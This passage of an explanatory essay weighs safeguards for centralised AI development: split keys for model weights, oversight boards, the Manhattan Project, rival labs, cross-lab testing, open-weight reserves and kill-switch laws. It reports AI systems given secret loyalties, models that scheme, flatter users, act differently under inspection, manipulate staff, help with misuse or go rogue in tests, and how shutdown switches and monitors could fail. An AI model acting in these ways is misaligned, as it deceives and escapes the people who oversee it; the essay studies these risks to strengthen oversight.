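The United States might join to share costs, to gain access to foreign researchers, and to keep its partners from withholding the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill thinks a treaty is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. He has also become less sure that the project is desirable. He now gives more weight to the possibility that improvements in software alone will produce only a modest explosion, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will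 solve alignment. Either would make the stage that a monopoly was meant to slow down less dangerous, but the risks of a monopoly would remain.

### Splitting a secret among several holders

MacAskill suggests encrypting the model weights and giving each founder a part, using Shamir's secret sharing. This method, published in 1979, divides a secret into shares so that any group of at least a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Because the weights are a very large file, the simplest approach is to encrypt them with a short key and split only the key.

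Suppose that the key is the number 6, and that any three of five holders should be able to rebuild it. The method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, while two points do not. Someone chooses a curve at random from those that give 6 when x is 0, for instance

f(x) = 6 + 2x + x².

The holders receive the values of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 9, 14, 21, 30 and 41. The person who made the shares then destroys the curve and the key. If the first three holders meet, they can calculate

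f(0) = 3 × 9 − 3 × 14 + 21 = 6.

Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. The first two holders on their own know only that the key equals the third holder's share minus 15. Since they don't know that share, they can't tell which key is right. (Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, because ordinary arithmetic would let two holders rule out some keys.)

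The number of shares needed is a compromise between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. For illustration, the table assumes that a thief has a 10 per cent chance of getting each share, each holder has a 10 per cent chance of losing theirs, and all these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief can rebuild the key | Chance that the owners lose the key |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
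| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Refusing to cooperate has the same effect as losing a share, so the threshold also determines how many founders it takes to veto unlocking a model. With nine founders and a threshold of six, any four could keep a stored model locked. The eight founders other than the United States could unlock it and run it on their half of the chips. If an American president seized the data centres on American soil, the allies would still have a working fallback of nearly equal strength.

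Secret sharing protects a model only while it is stored. To run the model, the project has to decrypt the weights and load them into the chips, where a thief or an insider with enough access could copy them. Each of the other safeguards in MacAskill's design also protects against some failures but not others.

| Failure | What would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A spy steals one founder's share | The split key | Copies of the model in use |
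| One government seizes the sites on its soil | Chips and key shares abroad | The model already running there |
| A fire or attack destroys one site | Data centres elsewhere | Any training that needed that site |
| The project builds a misaligned model | The shutdown switches, if somebody notices in time | Every stored copy of that model |
| Someone corrupts the model before the split | Nothing, until somebody finds out | Founders guarding a corrupted model |

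The last case is the most troubling. If an executive gives the model a secret loyalty before the project encrypts it, nine governments will protect a compromised model. The founders could reduce this danger by keeping shares of several earlier versions and by having their own experts examine each model and its training records before accepting a share. The split would then at least stop anyone from altering the stored copy after the examination.

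### Checks inside a national project

An international treaty may never happen, so Hastings-Woodhouse considers what an American government project could do on its own. She proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts.

The first feature she proposes is a faster way for bad news to reach the project's leaders. Technical staff would report to them every few months, whenever the computing power used for training increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she suggests something like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous while a representative argued their case to a panel from outside their chain of command.

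Her second feature would let any worried technician order a pause in a training run, as workers on Toyota's production lines can stop the line. A designated senior colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, so a saboteur could cause only a short delay.

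Congress would give a board of civilian technical experts binding authority to make the final decisions on safety. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before training, after the first stage of training, before the project used it internally and before anyone gave it more access. At each point, the developers would have to show that the risk was acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks present methods may make it impossible to show this for very advanced models, and concludes that the project should expect to pause.

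Inside the project, an audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for flaws in its safety methods, and a separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe but have no say over whether to proceed. A division outside the project would track Chinese progress and plan for crises, and a verification team would work on ways to check compliance with a future treaty. Finally, she would cap how much AI may speed up the research at a level people could supervise. If AI made research thirty times faster, they might have to do at least thirty times as much checking.

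These measures address misalignment better than a seizure of power. Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board as far as possible to technical safety and says the risks of concentrated power are outside her report's scope. The board could therefore stop a president from running an unsafe model, but would have no clear authority over a president who used a safe one against opponents. She does want a plan for responding to a coup by people inside the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or calling in the army, though the army could help only if it did not already depend on the project's AI.

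Harris and Harris give more attention to the chain of command. They would require several people to approve major decisions and forbid anyone to use a highly persuasive model alone. They would also let overseers speak directly to researchers, because labs have used their policy staff to filter what officials hear. They acknowledge that oversight conflicts with secrecy. Each additional overseer is another person who might leak, so a project that takes spying seriously will want as few as possible.

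### What the Manhattan Project shows

The Manhattan Project is the nearest historical example of most of these ideas. It shows that a single organisation can contain redundancy. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of producing material for a bomb would work, so the project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. It also studied two designs, a gun-type bomb, which would fire one piece of material into another, and an implosion bomb, which would squeeze a ball of it with explosives.

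In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the reactors released too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb, which would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Because a small group had already been working on implosion, the laboratory could switch to it within weeks, and it tested an implosion bomb a year later. The three uranium enrichment methods started as parallel alternatives, but by 1945 they were working in series, with each plant passing partly enriched uranium to the next.

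The Manhattan Project's redundancy worked because a measurement settled whether the plutonium gave off too many neutrons, and nobody's career or loyalty could affect the result. Separate alignment teams would have no equally decisive test. General Leslie Groves also commanded all of the project's alternatives, so they protected it against a technical dead end but not against a bad decision by him.

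The project's secrecy was less successful. Groves divided the work so that most people knew only their own part of it, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, independently passed details of the implosion bomb to the Soviet Union. Nobody caught either of them during the war. Fuchs confessed in 1950, months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American bomb, and Hall never faced charges. The secrecy also kept out nearly all of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. It therefore kept out potential overseers more effectively than spies. Fuchs and Hall copied the design without altering it, so their success is direct evidence about theft but only indirect evidence about subversion.

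The Manhattan Project is also evidence against expecting a monopoly to slow down. Its scientists thought they were racing Germany, which had in fact decided against a full-scale effort in 1942. Hastings-Woodhouse says that several of them later blamed such misjudgements for the project's lack of caution. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project went ahead with its first test in July, after accepting what its physicists considered a very small risk of igniting the atmosphere. The scientists who advised on using the bomb had no binding authority, and petitions from their colleagues did not change the outcome. By then the war with Japan had given the project a new purpose, and a monopoly created to win a race may likewise find another reason to continue after the race ends.

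Critics question how much of this history applies to AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear weapons and AI cause harm in different ways. A bomb kills people directly after a leader orders its use, whereas an AI model may do damage later, when members of the public misuse what a company has released. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a product that anyone can use and improve. An AI project would want millions of people to use its models, so following the nuclear example of guarding one dangerous device would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

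Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about individual power. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and the heads of AI companies make comparable decisions about releasing models. A national project that copied the nuclear chain of command would therefore give one person the kind of power that Hastings-Woodhouse's board is supposed to prevent.

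The economics have also changed since the Manhattan Project. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that private companies now supply most of the people, ideas and money. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, adds that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that merged the AI companies would take over a business on which many investors depend, and they would lose money whenever the project paused. Harris and Harris propose keeping investors interested by giving them a share of the income from the project's models, but this would preserve some of the commercial pressure that a monopoly was supposed to remove.

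The Manhattan Project relied on science it did not create. The National Interest (2025) attributes the bomb to decades of publicly funded research and openness among close allies, especially Britain. A secret AI project could similarly draw on published research for a while, but it would add little to it.

### Whether the checks would last

Forethought's main objection applies to all these safeguards. A company with competitors must keep selling access to its models and earning its customers' trust, or it will lose business. In a single project, such restraints would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The project's leaders could dismiss the board, narrow the audits or stop selling access, and they would be most able to do so once it was powerful enough for the safeguards to matter.

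Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell them to everyone else. That would spread the benefits and create more outside experts. But the project would still be a single point of control, because all the companies would depend on it for their next model. Whoever controlled its licences could favour friends or cut off critics. There is also an objection of principle that, even if the project treated everyone well, the rest of the world would depend on its goodwill and might never have had a proper chance to consent.

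A defender of a single project can reply that competition also depends on policy. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow the government to claim most of the country's AI chips. That could amount to a ban on private frontier training, though lawyers dispute how far the powers extend. A government willing to abandon its own project's rules might therefore be just as willing to shut down the project's rivals. Shutting them down would be harder, however, because rival companies have their own lawyers, investors and customers, and would still have working models while they resisted.

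The better reply is to put some of the checks outside the control of the project's leaders. A president can dismiss an American auditor, but cannot order the Dutch government to give up its share of a key or restart a data centre that Japan has switched off. To escape such checks, the project would have to train a new model on chips that its partners did not control. If it needed more chips for that, it would have to build new data centres, and Harris and Harris's sources say that nobody could hide the energy use of a large one. The partners might then have months to object, withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. They would have far less time if better software let the project pull ahead using only the American half of the chips, because they would see no construction.

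## Ways to keep alternatives available

A partner country may be able to stop a failed project by switching off a data centre, but someone still has to take over the project's work and find out what it has damaged. A fallback must be capable enough to do both, must not have failed as well, and must learn of the failure in time to act before the damage is permanent. Most proposals meet only some of these conditions, so governments would probably have to combine several proposals.

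### A second laboratory

Until 1952 only one American laboratory, Los Alamos, designed nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and campaigned for a competing laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the idea, partly because they expected a rival to take staff from Los Alamos. But the Air Force showed interest in funding a laboratory itself, and in September 1952 the commission opened one at Livermore, California.

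Livermore would have been a poor fallback in its early years. Los Alamos tested its first full-scale hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first test, in March 1953, was so weak that it left much of the tower under the device standing. By 1960, however, American submarines were carrying Polaris missiles with warheads designed at Livermore. A second AI laboratory might become useful sooner, but a government would still have to set it up well before anyone needed it.

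Los Alamos and Livermore became more important as checks on each other after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and scientists could no longer settle doubts about an ageing warhead by exploding one. Each laboratory's director reports every year on whether the weapons in its care are still safe and reliable, and federal law requires a "red team" that includes experts from the other weapons laboratories to challenge the findings. The two laboratories also assess each other's weapons independently, with their own computer programs.

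Warhead review is a better model for AI than the wartime project, because alignment also lacks a decisive test. The reviewers have the skill to find a fault, access to secret data about the weapon and a legal duty to look, whereas AI companies usually have only the skill. Reviewing a warhead is also easier in one respect, since a warhead doesn't behave differently under inspection, as an AI system might.

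The laboratories are less independent than they look. Both belong to the Department of Energy, and the University of California ran both for more than fifty years. They can catch each other's technical mistakes, but neither could do much if the president gave both an improper order.

A second AI laboratory would also be expensive, because it would have to train its own models. Forethought argues that a market can support two projects if the income from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. For example, if the income were $300 billion and training cost $100 billion, two projects that split the income equally would each make $50 billion. If the income were only $150 billion, both would lose money, and a government that wanted a fallback would have to pay for it. The government would also have to reward the second laboratory for finding faults, since funding it for overtaking the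 leader would intensify the race.

### Companies that test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual review in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both relaxed some of their models' safeguards so the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

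The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, without a web browser, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two models refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

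Anthropic tested models for flattery, sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found it useful that some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside its own priorities, such as whistleblowing.

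OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise. Each company knew its own models better than the other's. One set of OpenAI's tests also replayed attacks that people had developed against particular models, so other models might have had weaknesses that those attacks missed. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. The exercise also could not have tested a model that a failed project kept in-house.

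The two companies later discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage, but the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), which relies on a podcast's account.

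Ehsan suggests some obstacles to any such deal. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could distil the model. If the company under test releases a model after a rival's written warning, the warning becomes evidence against it. Companies that refuse to take part avoid that legal risk. A law requiring every company to take part would remove this advantage, but Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could use mutual certification to keep out smaller competitors without improving safety much.

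Elon Musk has proposed that rival labs review models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This would catch some faults earlier than the 2025 exercise could, but a project that only used its model internally would never trigger a review.

Outside evaluators can look inside companies without competing with them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they used internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what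 outside evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets. Evaluators cannot help a fallback if they find a failure but are unable to tell anyone. Contracts could keep trade secrets from the public while letting evaluators report a serious danger to a regulator, a court and a legislative committee.

### Limiting how far the leader can get ahead

A rival that hears about a failure also needs a model good enough to respond. Forethought suggests two rules to keep rivals close. The leader would have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, so an algorithm that gets the same result with half the calculations doubles it.

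The rule about weights limits the gap in capability rather than the delay. If the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a model trained with a tenth as much is

log 10 / log g

years behind. That is a year if g is 10, six months if g is 100 and four months if g is 1,000. As research speeds up, the leader has to sell newer models. A rule that made it sell every model after one year would do the opposite, because each year would contain more progress than the last.

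However, the rule has a loophole: if the leader jumps straight to a model with 100 times the effective computing power of its last one, it may have no intermediate model to sell. A regulator would have to require an intermediate model or limit the size of the jump. It would also have to measure how efficient the leader's algorithms are, but the leader understands them best and might understate their efficiency. Effective computing power in training also may not capture improvements the leader makes after training.

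Access to a leader's model and ownership of its weights give very different protection. Outsiders with access can look for faults by sending questions to a model on the leader's machines, but the leader can cut them off just when they need the model most. A buyer with the weights and enough chips can keep using the model whatever happens to the leader. But the bought weights may contain the same hidden loyalty or misalignment as the leader's current model if the fault was introduced early enough.

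These rules could also weaken the rivals they are meant to preserve. A company that can cheaply buy a model close to the best has less reason to train its own. After a few years it might have lost the staff and methods to do so, and be left reselling the leader's old model. A government could avoid this by requiring buyers to keep a training programme, though that would remove much of the saving.

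More copies also mean more chances of theft. If, to use an invented figure, the leader and five buyers each had a 10 per cent chance of losing the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 47 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the leader alone. The thief might get only the older model, but that could still be dangerous.

Forethought would deal with misuse by sharing different abilities with different people. It would share planning and strategy widely, since it thinks a monopoly on these would be more dangerous than general access. People who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first, so they could fix weaknesses before others found them. Employees and auditors would get the AI that does AI research. Several government bodies would oversee weapons design, which would not be widely shared. This approach works better if the developer sells access to the model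 rather than its weights, because a buyer with the weights can use everything the model knows and may be able to remove its restrictions. Forethought thinks that such measures, combined with outside oversight, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

### Buying from several suppliers

Governments can also keep rivals in business by buying from them. Forethought recommends that armies get their autonomous systems from several providers, so that subverting one provider doesn't give anyone enough machines for a coup. Both the AI inside the machines and the AI that helps design them must also come from several projects. An army that buys robots from four manufacturers still has only one AI supplier if all four use the same lab's model.

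With several suppliers, models from different labs could monitor one another in the most sensitive jobs. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a human-controlled remote off-switch that works even if the neural network doesn't behave as intended. The switch would be useful even if the army had only one supplier, but someone trustworthy would have to hold it.

Buying AI from more than one lab is practical while there are several good ones. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that merged the labs would lose this option and could not quickly get it back.

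Using several suppliers duplicates testing and maintenance, and their systems may not work well together. Some units would also sometimes have inferior equipment, which a general might reasonably question during a war. Having several suppliers gives an attacker more ways in, and a subverted system might attack the others if they share a network. Even so, this proposal does well on most of the conditions for a fallback, because the other suppliers' systems are already installed and their staff know how to run them. The army still has to find out which supplier has failed, and the sound systems have to be strong enough to resist the subverted ones.

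### One project for pre-training

Forethought proposes a compromise in which a central project does only pre-training (the first stage of training) and safety tests. This is meant to end racing without creating a monopoly on AI services. In a more detailed version, more than five companies adapt and sell the project's models, and the project itself may not sell services, lobby or advertise. Nobody else in the West may increase the computing power used for pre-training, so no Western competitor can push the project to cut corners.

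The project would still be allowed to adapt models for its own research, which is the use of AI that matters most for building a lead or planting a secret loyalty. Outsiders would therefore have to monitor its research agents closely, even though the project sold nothing.

How well the companies could serve as a fallback depends on where the fault arose. If one company adapts the model badly, its competitors have other versions ready. If the project shuts down or refuses to supply a critic, companies that hold the weights can carry on for a while. But a fault in the basic model would reach every company, and their later training might hide it without removing it. Unlike a closed monopoly, this arrangement would at least give several teams a commercial reason to examine the model, but the companies would have no independently trained model to replace it with.

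### A few licensed projects

A government could instead license two or three projects to train the most capable models and hold them all to the same safety rules. The licences could require each project to keep enough chips and staff in reserve to take over essential services, and to let the others examine its models. The government could also encourage the projects to use different training methods and suppliers, so that one fault would be less likely to affect them all.

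One objection is that the licensed projects would still race. Any training of significantly more capable AI would need approval from the central body Forethought describes, so that body could control the pace if it were willing to refuse. A company that expected approval whenever a competitor got it would have little reason to slow down.

A licensing body also creates a new dependency. If it approves a dangerous training method, every project may use that method, and corrupt leaders of the body can revoke an honest project's licence. Forethought points out that a good version of either arrangement, several projects or one, depends on the US government doing its job well, so neither arrangement avoids the problem if regulation is likely to be poor. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions matters more than the number of projects.

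### Open weights as a reserve

Using open-weight models requires no licence or cooperation from the leader, and nobody can recall them. They would remain an alternative even if every Western lab merged, as long as developers elsewhere kept publishing new ones. The best are a few months behind the leading closed models in general ability, so they could already replace them for much ordinary work.

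They would be much less useful against a capable model that was actively resisting. A reserve also needs chips, and after a merger the failed project might hold most of them. The best open-weight model in late 2026 is Chinese, so American officials would have to decide whether to trust it, and they might not have time to examine it thoroughly. Having the published weights makes an examination possible, but it could still miss a hidden loyalty.

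The objection about misuse is more serious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that publishing very capable models would drastically increase the danger from terrorists and other malicious people. The team doubts that better defences would be enough, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Openly available models would also let more groups do advanced AI research, which would make that research harder to stop later. An open reserve could therefore weaken an international agreement to halt AI development, which MIRI considers the more important safeguard.

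One compromise is a sealed reserve, in which several independent custodians would hold recent weights from more than one developer, along with chips to run them, and release them only after a failure. This would reduce misuse, but somebody would again have to declare that a failure had happened. It would also require regular practice, since a model that nobody has run for a year may no longer work with the systems it is meant to take over.

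### Duettmann's case for many centres of power

Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, wants to spread power much more widely than among a few licensed labs. Her *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists dangers of centralisation besides takeover and misalignment. A single organisation may lock in its own values, stagnate, or reward the most ruthless people in its struggles for control. A rival power might also attack first if it believed one project was about to dominate the world. Duettmann therefore sees keeping alternatives available as a way to reduce the temptation to attack, as well as to provide help after a failure.

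Her alternative includes many specialised AI systems that cooperate under shared rules, instead of one system that can do everything. One of her examples is seL4, a small, secure core for an operating system. Each program on it can reach only the parts of the computer it has explicit permission to use, and mathematicians have proved that this separation holds. Autonomous vehicles that used seL4 withstood hackers in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. If banks and power stations worked in a similar way, a subverted model inside one program could do less damage before anyone noticed, and a fallback would have more time to act.

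She also suggests training models in encrypted form, so that several organisations could work on one model without revealing their data or being able to steal the model. She acknowledges that the encryption is not yet practical for large AI systems. Other proposals include AI assistants that negotiate agreements for people, and forecasting systems that could give early warning of dangerous developments.

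Duettmann concedes that a world with many powerful systems could spread biological and cyber weapons, trap people in destructive competition and face constant attempts at takeover. She argues that such a world deserves more study than it gets, but does not claim that it is certainly safer. It is also unclear whether many specialised systems could resist one general system that was far better at combining different kinds of work. Her security measures are useful either way, because they would limit the damage from a failed project whether or not there were others.

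### Returning to an earlier model

A project without a rival may still be able to go back to a model from before the failure. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, after an update made the model flatter users excessively. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. That was an easy case, because users could see the fault, the company wanted to fix it and the earlier version was ready.

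If investigators don't know when the tampering began, they have to trade safety against capability. Suppose they see a 50 per cent chance that it began in the last three months, a 25 per cent chance that it began in the three months before that, and so on, halving each time. A model from three months ago then has a 50 per cent chance of being clean, and one from nine months ago has about an 88 per cent chance. But if AI has made research ten times faster, those nine months contain seven and a half years of progress at the old pace, so the older model might be far too weak to replace or investigate the current one.

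Digital fingerprints can help identify stored models that have been altered. Forethought recommends calculating a fingerprint from the weights immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one weight, so a match shows that nobody has changed the stored model since, though not that the model was sound in the first place.

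Old models are cheap to store but expensive to keep ready for use. A project could give an older model a small share of its everyday work, so that staff would know how to run it and notice if it stopped working with newer software. Switching back to the older model would not undo what the newer one had done, and if the project's leaders were responsible for the failure, they might refuse to switch.

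### Emergency powers and an international halt

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the US government overrule a project's leaders. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Pistillo and colleagues mention another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give the commerce secretary emergency powers.

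The Kill Switch bill would let homeland security officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. The sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had gone rogue in a security test. The definition fits misalignment better than subversion, because a company head who deliberately made a model loyal to himself could argue that the developer intended everything the model did. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the definition to actions that serve an undisclosed principal.

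An emergency order is useful only if officials know when to give it and what to switch off. Pistillo and colleagues suggest watching how long a company takes to review and fix the problems its monitors flag, because a sudden increase could mean its staff can no longer keep up. They also warn that a containment plan may fail if it assumes people are still running the research. Agents that direct the work might spread a problem through several systems before any employee noticed.

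A national order would not bind other countries, so MIRI's team wants an international "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would have to know where specialised AI chips are and check what people use them for. They could then use the Off Switch to impose a "Halt", a global ban on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers could show that it was safe to continue, which might take decades. MIRI argues that even people who don't expect to need a Halt should want the ability to call one, since the same monitoring could help against terrorism and other threats.

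A Halt could stop a misaligned project from training a stronger successor, and it wouldn't require anyone to have a model as good as the leader's. It would help less with a model already installed in ministries and armies, because governments might be unable to switch it off without a replacement. The monitoring depends on advanced training needing thousands of specialised chips, so a discovery that let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers would undermine it. MIRI accepts that the Off Switch would be difficult to build and that a Halt would delay the benefits of AI.

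Such a system could also concentrate power, because whoever controlled it could stop everyone else's research and secretly continue their own. MIRI rates the risk of locking in a bad regime or bad values as medium under a Halt and as high under an American national project. These ratings are the team's judgement, and the risk under a Halt would depend on how many governments could inspect the system and block its misuse.

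### Who could act if the government were compromised

The American emergency bills give the decision to cabinet members, whom the president can dismiss. If the president had subverted the leading project, the cabinet members might never give the order, or they might use the same powers to shut down the project's rivals, which would remove a fallback.

Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any central project. It also wants representatives of all the major parties to receive information about the project's capabilities, and suggests that AI systems alert several independent bodies if anyone asks for help with a coup. These measures make it more likely that someone outside the executive would learn of a failure. But a judge who orders a shutdown normally relies on the executive to enforce it, and a legislature may need weeks to pass a law.

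Congress could give some of these bodies the power to order a pause directly. In a simplified example with invented figures, three bodies each have a 20 per cent chance of being compromised when an emergency occurs and a 5 per cent chance each year of ordering a pause by mistake. The example assumes that these events are independent and that every uncompromised body recognises the emergency.

| Rule | Chance that no pause happens in an emergency | Chance of a mistaken pause in a year |
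|---|---|---|
| Any one body can order it | 0.8% | 14% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 49% | 0.01% |

A law could let any one body order a pause of a few days but require two to extend the pause. This would limit the harm from a mistaken pause without giving a compromised president a veto. The order should go to the project's leaders and to the people who can physically stop the machines, and the latter would need legal protection for obeying it.

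Allied countries are harder for a president to control, though they can lose their influence. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use the atomic bomb without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 and gave up its veto in 1948, when it still had no bomb of its own and could do little to make the Americans keep their promise. An ally with chips, staff and a recent model on its own soil would have a stronger position than one with only a treaty.

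Rival companies have a similar advantage, since they can examine a suspicious model or warn the public without anyone appointing them to do so. A compromised government could still seize their data centres, but it would have to do so openly.
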